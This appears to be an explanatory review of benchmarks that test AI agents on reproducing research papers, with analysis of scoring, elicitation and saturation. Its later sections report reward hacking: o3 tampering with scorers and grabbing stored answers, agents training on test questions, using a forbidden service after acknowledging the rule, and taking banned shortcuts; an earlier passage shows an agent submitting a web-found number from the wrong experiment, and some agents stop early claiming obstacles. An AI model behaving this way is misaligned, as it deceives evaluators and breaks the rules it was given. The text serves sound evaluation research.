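Some benchmarks test whether agents can obtain a published paper's results again. Benchmark designers can then avoid judging whether an idea is new, and the scorer already knows roughly what the results should be. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) notes that these benchmarks differ in how much of the original work the agent receives. Reproduction benchmarks supply the original code, replication benchmarks do not, and some benchmarks in between supply the code with parts removed.

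### Rerunning the authors' code

Running somebody else's code is harder than it sounds, because the authors may not have recorded which versions of the software libraries they used, and an old library may not work on a new machine. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were fully reproducible. In six cases, the volunteers could not fully reproduce the paper even after talking to its authors.

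CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published papers. It covers 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, with code in Python or R. The papers come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit "capsules" that bundle code, data and the software needed to run them. Checking whether an ordinary paper can be reproduced can take hours, so starting with capsules known to work saved much labour. The benchmark's developers filtered 5,090 capsules down to 90, keeping only those that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command and gave stable results.

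Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. In the table below, a Dockerfile is a file of instructions for rebuilding the software environment a program needs.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | The code, a Dockerfile and instructions | Run one command, then find the answers |
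| Hard | The code and the authors' README file | Install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answers |

The questions are the same at every level. An agent might have to report a neural network's test accuracy after the tenth round of training, or read a correlation off a plot of kitchen air quality. Each task includes at least one question that the agent can't answer by guessing, and the agent passes only if it gets every question right.

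Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times and accepted any answer within a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where t is about 4.3 for three runs. The interval therefore extends about five standard deviations on each side. If the three runs gave accuracies of 81, 82 and 83 per cent, an agent could report anything from 77 to 87 per cent. This is generous, but it affects few scores, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary.

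The best agent in 2024 was GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold adapted from the general-purpose AutoGPT. On the 45 papers held out for testing, it solved 60 per cent of the Easy tasks, 58 per cent of the Medium ones and 21 per cent of the Hard ones. Unmodified AutoGPT solved 7 per cent of the Hard tasks. On Hard tasks, agents often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they used up their budget. A larger budget helped only a little, because the agents that succeeded did so quickly. A successful attempt by GPT-4o cost $0.54 on average and a failed one $2.59.

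Every paper in CORE-Bench has working code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes this as a major limitation.

Siegel and colleagues excluded papers that don't reproduce from CORE-Bench because they wanted to measure whether an agent can run code, not whether a paper is right. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a paper that doesn't reproduce, which a journal editor would need it to do when checking submissions. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes another benchmark, REPRO-BENCH, that comes closer to testing this. Agents rate how well a social science paper's main findings hold up on a scale from 1 to 4, and their performance is still low.

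### From 21 per cent to saturation

Agents have since solved nearly all of the Hard level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted a scaffold based on Claude Code that scored nearly perfectly after people corrected a few grading errors by hand.

Nadgir and colleagues then searched the logs of strong agents for other faults in the tasks, both with a language model and by reading the logs themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers and questions that no agent could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, where an agent could read the answer in a file already in the folder without running any code. The 2024 agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

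The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The table shows some of the results.

| Scaffold | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 94.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51.3% |

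Each of the 39 tasks counts for 2.6 percentage points, so the order of the top scores means little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 91 per cent. But the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores is far too large to be chance, and it comes from the scaffold.

In one task, for example, the agent had to run a program that classifies data and report a measure of its accuracy. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found the data folder empty because its links pointed to a directory that didn't exist. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the program and traced a crash to a file path longer than the operating system allowed. It changed one setting and got the right answer.

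Across all the runs, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while agents that gave up on the original code and wrote their own succeeded 68 per cent of the time. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where some runs used one approach and some the other, which suggests that it didn't arise just because agents rewrote the code on harder tasks. Rewriting the code turns a reproduction into a small replication, with more chances to depart from the original method.

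To find out whether the high scores depended on the choice of fields, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, called CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"). Ten come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents, all run in Codex CLI, solved between 84 and 100 per cent of the tasks. The researchers had removed the last five faulty tasks after examining tasks that agents failed. This check would miss faulty tasks that agents passed, so the scores may be slightly too high, but nothing in them suggests that agents had merely adapted to the original fields.

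The agents were much worse at judging whether they had succeeded. In repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93 per cent, but the average reported confidence was 32 per cent. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a researcher couldn't use it to decide which results to check.

### Reproducing papers with an agent's help

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment to see how much time an agent saves. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result per paper from a set of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, for 50 sessions in all. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Without it, participants could search the web but not use generative AI.

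Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers limited sessions to three hours. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached that limit, and none of the sessions with the agent did. Participants found the agent most useful for installing software and running code. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent needed no help once someone had started it, so it may reduce human effort by more than it reduces time.

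The experiment did not establish whether the results were correct, because the researchers had no verified answers apart from the numbers in the papers. A quick session that ended with a wrong number could therefore count in the agent's favour. The participants had also helped to design the study and knew when they had an agent. The manual sessions excluded all generative AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent adds for someone who already uses a chatbot to debug code.

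### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

In ResearchGym, agents often failed even after the researchers described the winning idea to them. Replication tests this weakness directly, because the agent gets the idea from the paper and has to carry it out.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that had earned a talk or a "spotlight" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their subjects include reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods and the fine-tuning of language models. The OpenAI researchers estimate that an expert would need at least several days to replicate each one.

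The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can use the internet, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A program checked the logs for blocked web addresses, and the researchers gave zero to the ten runs out of 646 that had used them. In the main experiments, the agent had up to 12 hours, one A10 graphics processor and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, since some of the papers' experiments use such models.

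The agent submits its code with a script that runs everything. The researchers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script, so that the scorer can tell new results from numbers the agent had already saved to a file. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, which suggests that few agents attempted the papers' longer experiments.

### How the rubric produces a score

A replication can be partly right in many ways, so PaperBench uses a detailed rubric for each paper, which the agent never sees. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items, each of which the submission either passes or fails. The items are of three types, shown here with examples from a paper on predicting what a language model will forget.

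| Type of item | What the judge has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to do what the paper describes | Code to collect a model's predictions on a test set and mark them |
| Execution | The script ran that part of the code | The script tested the method on every model and dataset in a certain table and recorded the scores |
| Result match | The output agrees with the paper's finding | Removing one part of the method lowers its average score |

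The items form a tree. Related items sit under a heading, several headings sit under a broader one, and the top of the tree is the replication of the whole paper. Each item or heading has a weight that reflects its importance, and the score of a heading is the weighted average of whatever is directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose one experiment has a code item with weight 3, an execution item with weight 2 and a result item with weight 1. The agent writes the code correctly and runs it, but the result doesn't match the paper's. The experiment scores (3 + 2 + 0) / 6, or 5/6. If this experiment has weight 1 in the paper's overall score, and a second experiment has weight 2 and scores 1/2, the paper scores (1 × 5/6 + 2 × 1/2) / 3, or about 61 per cent.

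The agent in this example gets 83 per cent for an experiment whose result it failed to obtain. If the weights were reversed, the same work would get 50 per cent. Starace and colleagues scored more than just the results because they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the agent obtained half of a paper's results.

The rubrics also range in length from 94 to 2,551 entries, including headings. Each paper counts equally in the final average, so a typical entry in the shortest rubric affects the score about 27 times as much as one in the longest.

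### A language model as the marker

An expert needs tens of hours to mark a single submission by hand, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM judge. The judge grades each rubric item separately, using the paper, the rubric and the ten files it rates as most relevant to determine whether the submission passes that item.

To check the judge, the researchers marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's decisions with their own. The table gives the F1 score of each model they tried as the judge.

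| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The chosen judge, o3-mini, was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. Its marks still differed from the human markers' on about one item in six. These errors will mostly cancel out over hundreds of items unless the judge has a consistent bias, for example towards code that looks tidy, and five papers are too few to rule that out. When marking a result item, the judge is given the script and its output but not the rest of the source code, so a program that merely printed the expected numbers might pass.

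The marking is still easier than reviewing an original manuscript, because the rubric specifies what a good submission contains. It also costs much less than the agent's own work. A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper, and one pass through all 20 papers, including marking, cost about $9,300.

### The first scores and the human baseline

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0 per cent. Most of the other models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tried a second scaffold, which prevented the agent from stopping and prompted it to work in small steps.

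| Model | Main scaffold | Scaffold without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The second scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's. Starace and colleagues suspect that its instructions happened to suit OpenAI's models.

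The human baseline came from eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and participants chose the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. One of these four attempts ended after 24 hours of work. On the other three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6 per cent. The human score isn't comparable with Claude's 21.0 per cent, which is an average over all 20 papers.

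Even on the same three papers, the conditions favoured the people. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average of three runs, and the people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The change in scores over time is more informative than the final scores. o1 led at first because it could write a lot of code while the people were still reading the paper, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Experts and agents showed the same pattern on RE-Bench in 2024.

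### Scores since 2025

Progress on PaperBench is hard to follow because developers use different versions of it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, includes a ten-paper version in its tests of AI self-improvement. Scores on ten papers aren't directly comparable with scores on 20, since the papers differ in difficulty. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

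Another version, PaperBench Code-Dev, drops the execution and result items, so the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it. This makes marking about 85 per cent cheaper and removes the need for a GPU, but it makes the test much easier. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev and 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark.

The difference matters for the highest score in circulation. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a leaderboard that collects published results, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5 per cent without giving the version. If that is a full score, Kimi did about three times as well as the best agent in the main experiment of 2025. If it is a Code-Dev score, the improvement is much smaller. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results:

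full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

On this line, 63.5 per cent on Code-Dev corresponds to about 34 per cent on the full benchmark. This estimate is rough, because the correlation was weak (0.48) and a newer model may be better at getting its code to run.

Contamination is also a growing concern because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent to have affected the models of early 2025, but warned that later models might learn from the code in training.

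Falck and colleagues tested newer models on their benchmark, Replica, which has 310 tasks from a different set of 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one figure blacked out. It has an hour and a seventh of an H200 GPU to recreate the figure by running its own experiments. The full experiment often needs more time or compute than this, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

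The researchers used these tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs GPT-5.5 to write the code. On 68 test tasks from papers on AI for science, Faraday scored on average 6 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. The researchers report that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper described and less likely to write the expected output into the code.

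However, Faraday had an advantage because the scores come from an LLM judge, and the researchers had trained Faraday to earn high marks from the same kind of judge. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but on attempts where the judge had already rated it better. Their preference supports the judge's verdict in those cases, but it doesn't show how often Faraday would win if people graded every attempt.

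Outside machine learning, agents also have to operate specialist scientific software. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, covers 93 papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. An agent might need to build an electromagnetic model of an antenna, choose the numerical settings and judge whether the simulation has reached a stable answer. The agent writes its own code, so this is replication in the sense used for PaperBench, although UniPat AI calls it reproduction. As in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun the submission on a clean system and mark the new output against a hidden rubric.

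UniPat AI reports both the average score and the share of tasks on which the agent scored above 90 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the ten agents, averaged 59 per cent but scored above 90 per cent on only 13 of the 93 tasks, so its average on the other 80 must have been between 52 and 54 per cent. An agent that finished six papers in ten and failed completely on the rest would have about the same average, but would be far more useful to someone who needed finished replications. On 71 of the tasks, no agent scored above 90 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with PaperBench's, because the papers and rubrics are different.

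*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cautions that one-time tests go out of date quickly. On PRBench, for instance, no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish, but the models tested were older. This concern applies less to UniPat AI's results because they include one of the strongest models available.

### Where whole experiments break down

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can earn a respectable score for each part of an experiment and still almost never complete one. The benchmark has 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers at two leading AI conferences. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the original code with the relevant scripts removed. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion.

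An LLM judge compares the design, code and conclusion with the originals. For some attempts, a program also checks whether the code runs. The table gives the results for the two best models, both in the OpenHands scaffold.

| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Required parts of the code present | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code runs | 15.0% | 33.2% |
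| Conclusion correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, code and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All correct, and the code runs | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Part of this drop occurs because errors compound across steps. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each of four steps right would complete only about 66 per cent of its experiments. The first two rows also give partial credit, so their figures do not mean that one design in five was right. An agent could meet a fifth of the design criteria on every task without producing a single complete design.

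The rest comes from steps that looked successful on their own but didn't fit together. Code could run because it did very little. Claude's code ran in 33.2 per cent of the attempts that the researchers checked, but it both ran and was correct in only 14.9 per cent. For o3-mini the figure was 2.9 per cent. Kon and colleagues also found that agents in OpenHands often gave a plausible answer without running anything.

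The most common fault was code that lacked an essential part, such as a technique the method depended on, followed by misconfigured software. Agents also often misinterpreted results. One agent claimed that a technique improved a compressed model but had not compared the model with a version that lacked the technique.

The 0.5 per cent is now only a historical figure, because the models are old and 40 minutes is very little time. Current agents would probably do much better, as they have on CORE-Bench. But GPT-6 Astra still shows a version of the gap between partial and complete success on tasks with time limits of four hours or more.

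### What the agent doesn't have to work out

An agent that replicates a published paper doesn't have to choose the research question, the method or which experiments would count as evidence. In PaperBench, it also receives the authors' clarifications of anything the paper left vague, which an outside researcher would have to request by email.

The agent usually has the expected result too. If the paper reports 80 per cent accuracy and the agent's program gets 60, the agent has reason to look for a mistake. The original researchers had no such number, so if their program got 60 per cent, they had to decide whether the code was faulty or the idea was bad.

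Replication does require some judgement. Falck and colleagues point out that a paper is a compressed account of the work behind it, so the agent has to infer missing details. In Replica, it must also choose a smaller experiment without seeing the original figure. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers 39 attempts to replicate claims in the social and behavioural sciences, where replication often means testing a claim on new data, which the agent has to find itself. These are research decisions, but the published claim still determines what the experiment should test.

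A scorer that rewards agreement with the paper can also penalize correct work when the paper is wrong. Starace and colleagues found that authors' own code is often incomplete or buggy, and they wouldn't expect it to earn a perfect score. Yet the result items in PaperBench use the published findings as the correct answers, so an agent that did everything properly and discovered that a finding was false would lose the marks for not matching it.

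## When does a high score not mean what it seems to?

Scorers sometimes give an agent credit for work it never did. They can also penalise correct work, as PaperBench can. Even with a perfect scorer, a result can mislead if the scaffold limited the model's performance or a few lucky runs raised the average.

### Cheating on RE-Bench and PostTrainBench

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in METR's pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3, some runs earned impossibly high scores because o3 had tampered with the scoring program or obtained a stored answer instead of solving the problem. METR counted such attempts in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, about 30 per cent, but in only eight of 1,087 runs on the software tasks in HCAST.

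The cheating was concentrated in three RE-Bench problems. o3 tried to cheat in all 21 runs of Optimize LLM Foundry, 12 of 28 runs on the programming puzzles and 6 of 24 runs on the kernel problem. RE-Bench had a higher rate of cheating than HCAST, and METR suspects this is partly because agents on RE-Bench can read the whole scoring program. Agents also use this access to measure their progress, so removing it would change what the benchmark tests.

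The true rates of cheating may be higher. METR looked for cheats by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model search the logs, and it compared the two methods on runs by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting high scores found three cheats and the log search found four, with two found by both. If the two methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so the inspection found half of the cheats and the log search found two-thirds. Subtle cheating would probably escape both methods, which would make the total higher still.

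Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several instructions on Optimize LLM Foundry, with 20 runs for each. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the 15-point rise could easily be due to chance. o3 also seemed able to identify its plans as cheating, at least in some cases. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR knows of only one similar case of cheating among its human experts, who had a financial incentive to score well.

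On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues recorded 23 violations by five agents. Most involved training on the test questions, which some agents disguised as new examples. Kimi K2.5 submitted an already finished model after its own attempt to train one failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a forbidden service to generate training data several hours after acknowledging the rule against it.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

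The penalty for cheating can hide what an agent can do. Opus 4.6 made only 12 runs on HumanEval and committed eight violations there. If each violation came from a separate run, the penalty replaced the scores of two-thirds of those runs with the raw model's score. Its average of 24.7 per cent therefore mostly reflects the penalty, and the other four runs probably averaged 40 per cent or more. The penalty is a reasonable deterrent, but it combines ability and conduct in one number.

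### Three time horizons for one model

The treatment of cheating mattered far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
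|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure would put it far ahead of both.

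When a score is meant to measure ability, each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated relies on a guess about what it would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting these runs as failures assumes that it would have failed. This is about right for a model that cheats only when it is stuck, but too harsh for one that cheats whenever that is quicker. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on similar runs where it did not cheat. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon.

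METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI R&D. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on evidence from outside METR's own test: other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

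The most direct remedy would be to fix the faulty tasks and rerun the model on them. Until evaluators can do that, publishing the result under all three rules, as METR did, is much better than choosing one.

### How to expose a false gain

Evaluators can also check whether an improvement holds up on data the agent has never seen. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the training data and the public test share sources, but the hidden test uses new ones. Two of the tasks also contain a real pattern for an honest agent to learn. The third contains only noise, so an honest agent should report that it found nothing.

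Seven agents took the shortcut in 57.1 per cent of runs, according to two LLM judges. Half of the runs had no rule against shortcuts, so an agent told only to maximise the public score arguably did as it was asked. The other half explicitly prohibited shortcuts, but agents still took the shortcut in 54.0 per cent of those runs. The rule had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while four models showed no significant change.

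On tasks scored by accuracy, runs that the judges marked as reward hacking typically scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one. The typical gap for other runs was half a point. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but an evaluator without a judge could still treat a large gap as a warning of reward hacking.

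A hidden test won't catch an agent that interferes with the scoring. *BenchShield* (2026) found that agents often start to cheat partway through a run, after doing legitimate work, so neither inspecting the initial set-up nor checking the final answer is enough. Evaluators need to look for weaknesses in the environment before the run and keep records that show whether the agent used them.

AI companies could train their models not to cheat, but METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using what the monitor finds to repair the scoring program.

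### Low scores and elicitation

A low score can be misleading too, because evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and it includes choosing the scaffold, writing the instructions and setting the budget.

On PostTrainBench, changing the scaffold or the reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it acts) had unpredictable effects on scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored far higher in OpenAI's own scaffold than in an open-source one, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Anthropic's scaffold (17.1) and the open-source one (17.3). Raising reasoning effort from medium to high increased GPT-5.3 Codex's score from 13.8 to 17.8 but lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's from 19.7 to 17.2. Rank and colleagues suspect that the extra text filled the older model's memory, so it had to summarize its work more often, but the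 drop is also small enough to be due to chance.

Some models keep improving for longer than others when given more time. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit, so a five-hour test would have favoured Opus. Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher, so preventing agents from stopping early may raise their scores, as it did for o1 on PaperBench.

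The number of attempts also affects the score. o1-preview's medal rate on MLE-bench doubled with eight attempts instead of one. Running a model costs far less than employing an expert, as Wijk and colleagues point out, so giving both the same number of hours on RE-Bench may understate what an agent could achieve for the same money.

An honest success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may be due to the scaffold or the budget, and the same model might succeed next month with a better set-up. This is a serious problem for safety tests, where a low score can justify releasing a model. Evaluators should try several scaffolds, read the failed runs for avoidable obstacles and put similar effort into each model. They should tune the scaffolds on separate practice tasks, because tuning them on the test itself will exaggerate the model's ability.

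The scaffold can affect how often an agent cheats. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automatic search repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold to raise its score. The agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent on kernel-writing tasks that the search had not used. But when Prasad and colleagues moved two models to a different scaffold, they found no significant change.

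### When the best agents reach the top

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. When the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, and better models may end it.

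Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means the top models are almost tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7.

Hidden test questions gave no measurable protection against saturation, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had them, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. This is consistent with the results from BAITBENCH, because hidden data can expose one agent's false gain without keeping a benchmark difficult as models improve. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues caution that age still makes the comparison uncertain.

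They also found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions, but this partly follows from how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 92, their formula gives an index of 0.86 (high saturation) with 400 questions, but 0.48 (moderate) with 10,000. A larger test does separate models better, but the correlation is not independent evidence that larger tests stay difficult for longer. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't reliably distinguish saturation from stagnation.

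The 60 benchmarks do not include MLE-bench, RE-Bench or PaperBench, but the findings probably apply to these three in part. Their small number of tasks is a particular concern. CORE-Bench, which has 39 tasks, can no longer rank the best agents.

Developers can replace a benchmark that has stopped being useful or make it harder. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing a software-engineering benchmark that the company had helped create, because contamination was growing. Rank and colleagues plan to update PostTrainBench with harder target tests and newer raw models. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, but leaving a faulty benchmark in use is worse. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026), a presentation of the same study, warns that saturation on a benchmark with known flaws can make people wrongly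 confident that a question about AI capabilities is settled.

### How wide is the interval with seven tasks?

Suppose an agent gets these normalised scores on a benchmark with seven problems: 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.3. The average is exactly 1, which on RE-Bench would match the reference solution. The standard deviation, s, is about 0.68, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is

1.0 ± 2.45 × s / √7 = 1.0 ± 0.63

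where 2.45 is the value from the t-distribution for seven observations. The agent's average on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 1.63. Without the highest score, the average would be 0.78.

Pass-or-fail scores are also uncertain when a benchmark has few tasks. An agent that passes four of seven tasks has a success rate of 57 per cent, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 to 94 per cent.

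Repeating the runs helps less than it might seem to. If there are m tasks with r runs each, the standard error of the average is

√(a² / m + b² / (m · r))

where a is how much the agent's true average varies between tasks, and b is how much its score varies between runs of the same task. With seven tasks, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, one run per task gives a standard error of 0.30, and ten runs per task reduce it only to 0.23. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 0.23, because the benchmark would still contain only seven tasks. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, since a hard task affects both.

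Most benchmarks have few runs as well as few tasks. PostTrainBench ran each task three times for the leading agents in their own scaffolds and once for the others. The overall averages were fairly stable across runs, but scores on individual tests were not. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 per cent on function calling, with a standard deviation of 41 points. With that much variation, a single run is very weak evidence of an agent's ability on that test.

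### What a report of a score should state

To make a score interpretable, evaluators should state:

- which model, scaffold and reasoning setting they used, and whether they tuned the scaffold on the test tasks;
- the limits on time, computing power and model usage, and how much of each the agent used;
- how many attempts the agent made, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt, including how they chose the best one;
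- how they looked for cheating, how many runs they flagged, and how the score changes if those runs count as failures, count as successes or drop out;
- the result for each task, the number of runs and a confidence interval that reflects the number of tasks;
- any known errors or leaked answers in the benchmark, and how close other agents already are to the top score.

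## What do reviewers make of papers written by agents?

Replication benchmarks can compare an agent's numbers with published ones, but a paper on a new question has no such numbers to match. Some evaluators therefore have an agent write a complete manuscript and ask reviewers to judge it, as a conference would. This approach covers the whole research process and applies a standard that researchers already use for each other's work. But reviewers normally see only the manuscript, so their judgments may depend as much on the writing as on the research.

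### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides its work into four phases. After the user names a field of machine learning, a language model proposes research ideas, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan. It searches a database of academic papers and discards any idea too close to existing work. The system then runs the experiments, keeping notes, and writes a paper from its notes and plots. Finally, an AI reviewer grades the manuscript.

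The 2024 version started from code that a person had written for each topic, and it ran its experiments in a fixed order. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) does not need this starting code, and it replaces the fixed order with a search through a tree of alternatives. The search has four stages: getting a simple prototype to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter.

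Within each stage, the system writes several programs in parallel. It tries to repair broken programs and improve working ones, as does AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold that inspired this design. It also treats a program as broken if a model that can read images finds a fault in its plots. AIDE judges programs only by their validation score, whereas here a language model also considers how the training went and how good the plots are. At the end of the stage, the language model picks the best program as the starting point for the next stage.

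### Three papers for one workshop

In 2025 the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45 per cent of submissions. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

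The successful paper tests a way to train neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalizes large changes between a network's successive internal representations. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not help much and sometimes made results worse, so the paper suited a workshop on negative results.

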